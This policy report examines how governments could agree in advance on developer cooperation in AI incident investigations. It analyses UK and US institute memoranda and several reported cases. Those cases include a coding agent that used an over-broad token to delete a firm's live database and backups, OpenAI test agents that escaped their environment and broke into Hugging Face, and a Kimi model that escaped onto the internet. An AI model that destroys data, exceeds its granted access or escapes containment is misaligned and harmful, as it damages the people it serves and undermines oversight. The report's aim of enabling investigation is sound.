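# Pre-agreed terms for developer cooperation in government AI incident investigations

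## What an AI incident investigation needs from the developer

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into why an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Governments have run similar inquiries for decades after air crashes and chemical explosions. For AI, the UK and the US each have one civilian office with the technical skill to examine a model in detail, and both offices mainly do testing. They work through agreements with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The signatories wrote those agreements for testing and research. How well the agreements would work after a failure in a deployed model (one that customers or the public can use) depends on terms that the two sides can settle beforehand or leave until an incident happens.

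The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the simpler names "UK institute" and "US institute". The two have had an agreement since April 2024 to share information about the risks of AI models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible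 model, and explore exchanging staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

Neither institute is a regulator. The US institute's description of its work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers and unclassified evaluations of their systems, and mentions no power to demand anything. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the office still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. A June 2026 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a NIST centre for AI by statute. The UK institute is part of a ministry, and no Act of Parliament gives it authority over developers.

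The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

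### What an agreement can oblige a company to do

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of shared intent that usually has no legal force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the US institute's August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as frameworks under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement names no penalty for a company that withholds a model. If a signatory declines a request, the institute cannot go to court, but it can complain privately or publicly and stop giving the company the feedback that made the arrangement worth having.

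A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a firmer instrument, and only US federal laboratories can use it. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that government scientists and private firms could work on the same project. Both sides may contribute people, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside party may contribute money. The statute forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information it gets from its partner. A company that signs a CRADA must make the contributions that the agreement and its research plan assign to it. An investigator could therefore use the CRADA to demand the transcripts of a failed run only if the plan covered them, and the parties would have written that plan for a different purpose.

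An ordinary binding contract can impose the strongest obligations. It can require a company to preserve records for a fixed time, hand over named categories of data within a set number of days, and make particular engineers available. If the company doesn't comply, a court can award damages or order performance. Under English and American law, each side normally has to give something in return, so the government needs to offer something the company wants, most obviously a purchase. Like any contract, it binds only the parties, and only to what the text contains. Litigation is also slow, and an investigator who wins access a year after the failure may find little evidence left.

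### Evaluation and investigation

Both institutes built their reputations on evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An investigation explains something that has already happened. The skills overlap, but investigators need different things from the developer than evaluators do, as a failure from the spring of 2026 shows.

On 24 April a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records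 of people arriving to collect their cars. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment (a practice copy of the system) and used an access token with broad permissions to delete the live data. Railway later helped to recover it.

Suppose an institute had tested for this before the agent's release. Its staff would build a dummy company, leave a token with excessive permissions within the agent's reach, assign some routine chores and run the test a few hundred times. They would then know how often the agent destroyed data, and how much less often it did so with a certain safeguard switched on. The testers choose the conditions and can repeat them, and no real customer loses a reservation. The developer generally wants the result as much as the government does, because it has a product to ship.

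An investigator works backwards from the run that went wrong. They need to know what instructions Cursor's software added to the user's request, whether the model mistook the live database for the practice copy or recognised it and deleted it anyway, and whether Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Each answer points to a different repair, in Railway's deletion procedure, Cursor's permission checks or Anthropic's training, and to a different company at fault. When Railway announced that it had restored the data, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Cursor and Anthropic had made no such statements. A test that measured a deletion rate of, say, two per cent would help to show that the accident was not a one-off, but it would not show which of the possible causes produced this one.

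### What the developer holds

A much larger incident in July 2026 showed how much an outsider can learn without the developer's help. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*, by Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, recounts that Hugging Face knew at that stage that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI supplied that information on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. With its own logs and a capable team, Hugging Face could establish what the intruder had done, but very little about why.

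*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the questions still open after both companies' first statements. How hard was the test environment to escape? What prompts and incentives did the agents have? How did the models differ from the versions on sale? Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before, how did it detect this one, and how long did it take to stop it? The developer holds nearly all of the material needed to answer these questions, in four places.

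The first thing investigators need is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, or controlled access to a system running them, investigators can put the same model back into the same situation and change one condition at a time until the behaviour disappears. Ordinary customer access is a poor substitute because the developer may have updated or withdrawn that version, and the model's safeguards may block the requests a reconstruction needs. Hugging Face ran into such safeguards during its own analysis, when commercial models refused to process the attacker's commands, and it turned to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the model that failed is itself open-weight, investigators can rerun it without asking the developer, but they still lack everything else they need from the developer.

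Investigators also need transcripts, which record a run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. When the model has been deployed, the customer often holds part of this record, but developers commonly withhold the full reasoning from customers. Investigators may need that reasoning to determine, for example, whether an agent tried to hide its actions. Training records can show whether training rewarded the behaviour under investigation, for instance by giving credit for finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them. They can also show what the developer had already noticed and tried to correct.

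Finally, investigators need access to the developer's staff. A log may show when an alert went off and that someone dismissed it, but an engineer who was on duty can explain what the alert normally meant. Staff also know which records exist, and outsiders cannot request a file unless they suspect it exists.

For a deployed product, the evidence may be even more scattered. In the PocketOS case, four companies would each have held some of it, and an agreement with Anthropic alone would not have bound Cursor or Railway.

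Courts, prosecutors and some regulators can compel evidence, within limits. The institutes have more technical expertise but have to ask developers for information. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena argued in *The Guardian* that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the July incident. As far as they knew, the only outsiders to examine it had done so with OpenAI's consent and at its discretion. Mandatory reporting adds little. On their reading, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and arguably did not cover this one at all.

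### Four questions to put to any agreement

What the institute gets when it asks depends on the answers to four questions, whatever legal form the agreement takes.

1. *Whose staff work on the case?* Company engineers might answer written questions, join the investigating team, or carry out the analysis themselves and hand over the result. An office with $10 million a year will lean on them heavily. It then becomes important who directs those engineers while they work, and whether their employer can call them back.

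2. *What data do investigators see?* The range runs from a summary written by the company's lawyers to raw transcripts and the freedom to run the model. Selection is easy to overlook here. A thousand transcripts that the company picked may tell an investigator less than fifty that the investigator picked. Customers' personal data and the company's proprietary information, meaning its trade secrets and other confidential business material, also need rules for handling.

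3. *Who decides what is published?* A company might hold a veto, a right to strike out trade secrets, or only a right to read the draft first. At present, as Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complains, frontier developers largely settle for themselves how they disclose incidents and what reaches researchers or officials. Governments can keep quiet too. The US institute has stopped publishing its research, Associated Press reports.

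4. *Who controls scope and conclusions?* Scope means which events, models and dates the team may look into. Investigators with every transcript from the week of a failure, and no right to ask about the month before, could describe the failure accurately and miss its cause. Conclusions raise the matter of who signs the finding and who can alter it. Pressure on that point can come from the state as well as from the company: two former officials told Associated Press that the US institute's staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, and critics of the arrangement fear that it could lead to altered or muted findings.

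### The argument for agreeing terms in advance

A government could leave all four questions until something goes wrong and bargain over them then. The argument against waiting is about incentives, and its steps are these:

1. Before a failure, no company knows whether it will be the one under investigation.
2. Each company therefore has reason to weigh a proposed term from both sides, as a burden if its own model fails and as a protection if a rival's does.
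3. After a failure, the company responsible knows which side it is on, and it has reason to narrow what investigators can see.
4. So governments will find good terms easier to get beforehand.

The first two steps work like insurance, which people can buy on reasonable terms only before a fire. A developer that never has a serious incident can still be harmed by another developer's. Customers may lose confidence in all similar products, legislators may respond with rules for every company, and the developer's own models may have the same flaw. Such a developer would want someone competent to find the cause quickly, and might accept a general duty on developers to open their records in return.

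The third step rests mainly on legal exposure. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was planning to demand information and testimony from top executives at the leading AI companies, according to International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026). *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the July breach. Lawyers for a company in that position have to treat each transcript it hands over as a possible court exhibit. None of this is evidence that OpenAI withheld anything, but it shows how quickly legal action can follow candour. Customers of a failed product may act faster than any state. PocketOS's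 founder wrote in his public account of the deletion that he had contacted legal counsel.

Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure also penalizes openness, because companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that do not. The temptation to stay silent is probably strongest where no outsider has noticed anything. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, as observing that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while an incident contained within a developer's own systems can stay hidden (CNAS, 2026).

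A second, more practical reason to settle terms early is that evidence can disappear while lawyers are still arguing over a confidentiality clause, because companies delete logs on a schedule and replace models every few months. Shareef wrote that access and data handling should be "agreed before an incident rather than negotiated during one". He was discussing the tools governments would need for their own forensic work, but the advice applies at least as well to records that only the developer holds. The argument is most open to objection where it assumes that a company that signs early will still honour the agreement when the third step comes true.

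## The UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the UK institute's parent department, agreed memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers and published the texts. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. DSIT published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) on 21 July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) on 11 December.

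The memoranda are mainly about economic growth, science and better public services. Each has a short passage on security, and an investigator would have only that passage to rely on after a failure.

### The wording on security

Anthropic and DSIT agreed to "continue their research collaboration" through the company's existing partnership with the UK institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and reduce those risks. The memorandum doesn't describe the partnership, so a reader can't tell what is supposed to continue.

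OpenAI's commitment is looser. The company and the government "will collaborate" to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with the institute to develop a new technical information sharing programme, but the parties did not commit to creating one. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach exactly a year after the memorandum was published. The memorandum had not obliged it to tell the UK government sooner.

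Google DeepMind offered the most. It agreed to give the UK institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to take part in an "enhanced technical information exchange" on subjects including emerging security risks. The parties did not define "priority", which could mean earlier access than other outsiders get, or deeper access. They also did not specify which version of a model the institute may use, so the promise might not cover the version that failed. Access to a model also does not include transcripts of what the model did for customers.

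All three memoranda are voluntary and contain the words "not legally binding". Each is without prejudice to binding agreements, so a firmer contract could exist alongside any of them, though no such contract is public. Only the DSIT memorandum with Google DeepMind has a fixed term, which runs for 36 months from the last signature, to about the end of 2028. Either side could leave earlier without legal penalty, so the term may be useful mainly as a date by which to renegotiate.

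### Four questions, mostly unanswered

The table shows how far each text answers the four questions about staff, data, publication and control.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff in an investigation | No term | No term | No term; possible engineering help for public services |
| Data | Economic usage data only | No term | Data protection law applies; no personal data without a data sharing agreement |
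| Publication of findings | No term | No term | No term |
| Scope and conclusions | No term | No term | No term |

None of the three memoranda commits the company to making an engineer available after an incident. Google DeepMind's says the company "may offer engineering expertise" to government departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. That offer is in the section on transforming public services, and the security section has no equivalent. OpenAI's memorandum mentions AI skills workshops in its section on adoption. Company engineers already work with the institute's researchers, as they did on joint safeguard tests in 2025, so an investigator would probably know whom to contact. But without an agreement, a cautious legal department could stop an engineer from talking.

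Anthropic's memorandum refers to its Economic Index, which gives the government information about how people use AI at work and in the wider economy. Anthropic says it builds the index from anonymised conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Such data suits a study of the labour market, but an investigator trying to find out why Claude gave a particular person dangerous advice would need that person's conversation.

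Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a real data clause, and it could slow an investigation down. The parties may not process personal data between them until they have an appropriate data sharing agreement. Suppose Gemini, Google's chatbot, had encouraged several users to harm themselves over weeks of conversation. Those conversations would be the main evidence, and would be full of names, health details and family troubles. Before Google DeepMind could hand them over, the two sides would have to agree on terms such as what the institute may use the data for, how it will store them and when it will delete them. The investigators would have to wait for that agreement to be written unless the two sides had drafted it beforehand.

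The clause has no legal force of its own because the memorandum isn't binding. Google's lawyers would still have good reason to observe it, since UK data protection law applies regardless. The same law would apply to conversations stored by OpenAI or Anthropic, so investigators could face a similar delay there even though those companies' memoranda lack the clause. The difficulty also extends beyond chatbots, since a transcript from a case like the PocketOS deletion could contain the names of people who had hired cars.

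Under these texts, no company can veto publication, and the institute has no stated right to publish. In practice, the institute does publish unwelcome findings. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions an institute blog post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Anthropic's Mythos 5. An incident report would be harder to publish because it would draw on records the company had supplied in confidence, and the two sides would have no agreed procedure for deciding what to remove.

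OpenAI's promise to collaborate on understanding "security risks" could cover almost any incident, provided that OpenAI agrees to include it. The institute has no right to ask about a particular date, model or decision. The memoranda also don't entitle the companies to edit the institute's conclusions, so any pressure to change those conclusions would have to come from outside the agreements.

### One department for adoption and security

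When DSIT signed the memoranda, it was responsible both for the UK institute and for bringing AI into public services. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and described this as building on the February 2025 memorandum. If Claude had then failed badly somewhere else, DSIT would have been investigating the failure while also offering Claude to job-seekers through the assistant.

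The government has since broken up DSIT, but the overlap remains. Under Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and public sector adoption passed to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The AISI website still described the institute as a DSIT directorate in October, although a Cabinet Office spokesperson had answered ITPro's questions about the institute in September. The break-up probably makes little difference to the Google DeepMind memorandum, because the technology secretary signed it on behalf of the Crown.

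Having one department do both jobs has an advantage, since the government could use its purchase contracts to require companies to assist an investigation. However, under the general terms of the memorandum with Google DeepMind, participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitive processes. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it also means that the government can't consider how well Google cooperated under the memorandum when it awards a contract.

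Developers also help fund a research programme run by the institute, which could create a conflict of interest if the institute had to investigate them. OpenAI has pledged about £5.6 million to the programme, called the Alignment Project, and Microsoft has added further support, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's pledge was roughly a fifth of the project's total of over £27 million. Anthropic backed the project at its launch in July 2025, UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reports. The money supports research on keeping AI systems under human control, and there is no sign that it has influenced any evaluation. However, the memorandum with OpenAI has no conflict-of-interest clause, and the clause in Google DeepMind's memorandum covers only procurement.

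### The agreements that remain unpublished

The three memoranda are the public part of a larger set of arrangements, and the rest probably matters more to an investigator.

The day DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the institute and the company announced a separate memorandum on research. Neither released the text. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. Isaac and Larter (2025) give the company's slightly different account in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. They write of sharing "our proprietary models, data and ideas", whereas the institute does not mention models. They also add a third research area to the institute's two, the social and emotional effects of AI on its users. These differences may only reflect drafting, but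 outsiders cannot check without the memorandum's text.

The research memorandum appears to come closer than the published one to what an investigation would require. It covers proprietary data, and its subjects include monitoring a model's written reasoning, a skill investigators would need. But it is still an agreement about research. Joint publication works well when both teams want the paper to appear, but if the subject were the company's own failure, the company could delay the report by declining to sign.

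The institute's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, is also known only from announcements. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* says the partnership covers methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research into how conversational systems deal with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the UK work in almost the same words. Neither covers what would happen if one of those conversations led to harm.

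The last arrangements cover the institute's testing of models before their release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* calls them "voluntary agreements". The institute referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The government has not published the terms of these arrangements.

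This reticence goes back to the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The companies he meant included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the government's summary, both sides recognised that they had a role in testing models before and after deployment. The reference to testing after deployment could have led to an arrangement for deployed models that go wrong, but the government never released a detailed text and may not have had one. When people later argued about whether some companies had broken the pledge by releasing models untested, they had no published term to cite.

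### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. ITPro, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in his letter to the committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers.

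Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos 5.1 because no organisation outside the US had access to it.

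On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American position. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

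Anthropic broke no term of its memorandum, because it had never promised the institute a model. The reports mention no agreement that the British government could have invoked, and the government recovered its access through several weeks of diplomacy. That delay was tolerable for a planned test, but in an investigation, logs scheduled for deletion could be lost in that time. The episode also weakens the assumption that a company's willingness to cooperate is enough. All three signatories are American (the Google DeepMind memorandum is with Google LLC of California), and a British investigation could stall if the US government asked the developer to withhold an unreleased model or internal records that the investigators needed.

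However, the White House request concerned new models, while an investigation would usually concern one already on sale, which the institute could use like any other customer. That access would be enough to investigate some failures, but for others investigators would still need records that only the developer holds.

### What a freedom of information request could reach

Anyone can request the unpublished texts under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to recorded information held by public authorities. The authority must normally reply within 20 working days. The Act covers the UK institute because it is part of a government department, but it doesn't cover the developers. If the institute's staff had only viewed transcripts on a company's own system and kept no copies, the institute would probably have nothing to release.

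Two exemptions protect company information that the institute does hold. Under section 41, an authority can withhold information it obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. This doesn't require a binding contract, since English law can recognise a duty of confidence from the circumstances in which a company shared the information. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but the authority can withhold these only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, although the law of confidence itself allows for disclosures in the public interest.

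Other exemptions could apply to an incident file. They protect personal data, national security, relations with other states, and unfinished research that the authority intends to publish. Together, they would probably keep raw transcripts, training records and user conversations from being made public.

A request for the agreements themselves is more likely to succeed. Disclosing a clause on who may publish a finding, or how many days a company has to comment on a draft, would reveal little of commercial value. Section 41 would also be harder to invoke for negotiated terms, because the institute did not simply obtain them from the company. A requester who was refused could complain to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Act, and then appeal to a tribunal.

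*UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance, a consultancy, used a request under the Act to ask DSIT what had come of the agreement with OpenAI. DSIT replied that it had run no trials under the agreement in seven months. The answer concerned public service projects, so it is not evidence about OpenAI's work with the institute. But it shows that the Act can reveal whether the parties are using an agreement, even where the details stay confidential.

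### Changes up to December 2026

By December 2026, no revision of the three memoranda had come to light, nor had any new published memorandum with a frontier developer. The institute's newer agreements were with other governments. It signed a memorandum with its Australian counterpart in May (UK government, *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*) and renewed a partnership with Canada's institute in October (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Both provide for sharing information about frontier AI, which might help if one model caused harm in several countries, but neither binds a developer.

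In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. According to The Tribune, Narayan promised in his October speech that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected.

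On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents" and independent experts could check developers' risk management. He had pressed Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the dangers two days earlier, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He announced no change to the memoranda the three companies had already signed.

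## The US institute's agreements with five developers

The US institute has testing agreements with five frontier developers. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Nobody appears to have published the full text of any of the agreements. Public information about them comes from NIST's announcements, the companies' accounts and press reports.

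The May announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the department did not immediately explain why. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had told the institute to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. The wording survived, partly because NIST had also emailed it to subscribers. The institute kept testing models, and none of these reports suggests that the agreements lapsed.

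### What the announcements promise

The 2024 memoranda provided for access to new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing safety risks. NIST said the institute would work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and 14 other companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the memoranda went further than those commitments by allowing the government to review the models themselves.

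In the 2026 announcement, NIST said the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release and to conduct "post-deployment assessment and other research". Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do when safeguards don't block them. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies that the institute convenes. The institute had completed its 40 or more evaluations under this system.

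The emphasis had also changed, from research "across a range of risk areas" in NIST's 2024 announcement to mostly national security in the 2026 one. NIST said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A developer that didn't want to cooperate could argue that an incident wasn't a national security matter, which would be easier if a coding agent had deleted a car-rental firm's bookings than if an agent had broken into another company's servers.

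The legal form of the newer agreements is also unclear. NIST used the term "Memorandum of Understanding" in 2024 but only "agreements" in May 2026. The form matters to an investigator because a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would bind the company more firmly than a memorandum. NIST's contract for its AI consortium is a public CRADA, but there is no sign that the five agreements follow it.

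### Staff, data, publication and control

Neither announcement mentions company staff. The only people the 2026 text adds are evaluators from elsewhere in government. They could help an investigation, since an office this small would need to borrow specialists, but they could also make a company more guarded. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and that two lawsuits were unresolved when NIST announced the renegotiated agreement. NIST did not rule out evaluators from the Defense Department. Anthropic's lawyers would want to know who else in government would read the transcripts of a failed run before releasing them.

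The main data the companies contribute is the model itself. A version without safeguards would help investigators in some cases, such as when they need a model to analyse an attacker's commands without refusing. But to reproduce a failure in a product, they would need the version that customers had, with the same safeguards and surrounding software. NIST said the agreements support "information-sharing" but did not specify what information. Neither announcement covers transcripts, training records or customers' personal data.

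NIST also didn't say who may publish a finding. When testing takes place in a classified environment, an investigator can't release a report that draws on classified material until officials declassify it, even if the company has no objection.

The announcements neither give the developers a right to limit the institute's questions or edit its findings nor rule one out. NIST described one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide what to do about a finding.

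### Could "post-deployment assessment" cover an investigation?

A government lawyer could read the phrase broadly enough to cover incident investigations. In ordinary English, an inquiry into why a released model harmed someone is an assessment after deployment, and "other research" is broader still. NIST also wrote that the agreements have the flexibility to "rapidly respond".

But they are meant to respond to "continued AI advancements", and NIST did not mention accidents. It said only that the agreements "enable" this work, so a developer may be free to decline. More fundamentally, an assessment is normally of a model rather than an event. After the PocketOS deletion, the institute could probably have used the phrase to obtain Claude Opus 4.6 for testing, but it would have had a much weaker claim to Anthropic's transcript of the run.

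The Hugging Face breach fits the wording less well. The agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI, so the company could have argued that the models involved were not deployed. The promise of evaluation before release might not have applied either, since it covers government tests and OpenAI was running this one itself.

The institute's practice suggests that it uses "assessment" in the narrower sense. In July 2026, it and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, the same model got out of a testing environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Khanna (2026)). The July assessment gave reason to expect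 that sort of behaviour, but to explain the escape, investigators would need the logs of the run and the configuration of the test environment, which the outside testers would hold.

A developer acting in good faith could still accept the generous reading, though after a failure its lawyers would probably prefer the narrow one.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

Developers have cooperated closely with both institutes on released products when everyone wanted to repair a fault. In July 2025 the US institute tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute's staff had early access, which helped them understand the system, and later tested the released version. They found two previously unknown weaknesses that could have exposed users to a skilled attacker,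 and reported them immediately. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

The UK institute had started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others one at a time. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response.

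Both institutes also tested, before and after deployment, the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave them early versions of the filters, live scores showing how the filters rated each request, models with different levels of protection, and internal documents, including a list of weaknesses it already knew about. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the fault. The teams were in contact every day at critical stages.

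An investigator would want much of this material, especially the list of known weaknesses. The tests show that the companies can give government staff deep access without delaying their products for long. However, the evidence comes mainly from the companies, which chose what to hand over. Neither company mentioned giving the institutes customers' conversations, training records or the history of its decisions.

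A fault found by testers is also an easier case than harm already done. The testers have a complete record of a failure they caused, and the company can present the repair as good news, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in posts on 12 September 2025. After harm has occurred, the records are harder to assemble and the company has legal reasons to withhold them.

A repair would not be enough either. OpenAI could fix the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent within a day without anyone having to establish why its own security staff had missed them. That would be one of the main questions in an investigation, and the people best able to answer it would have the most to lose.

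The companies also gave the public the fullest account of the tests. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from 25 September, both refer readers to the two company posts. OpenAI credited the ChatGPT Agent test to the US institute alone, while NIST said the US institute worked with both companies in partnership with the UK institute. This discrepancy hardly matters for a successful test, but if the institutes handled an incident in the same way, the company under investigation would write the main public record of it.

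### A small office without a permanent director

The US institute would have limited resources for an investigation. Its $10 million a year is about half of one per cent of NIST's total appropriation, which an April letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) gives as $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US institute's, a smaller gap than the Associated Press reported, and its staff at more than three times as many. On either estimate, an inquiry lasting several months would take scarce staff away from testing new models.

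The institute's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The institute still had no permanent director in November.

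The vacancy would matter most in the first days after a failure, when someone has to call the developer's chief executive, refuse unreasonable conditions and decide whether to open an inquiry. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time for this, and developers may doubt that his decisions will last.

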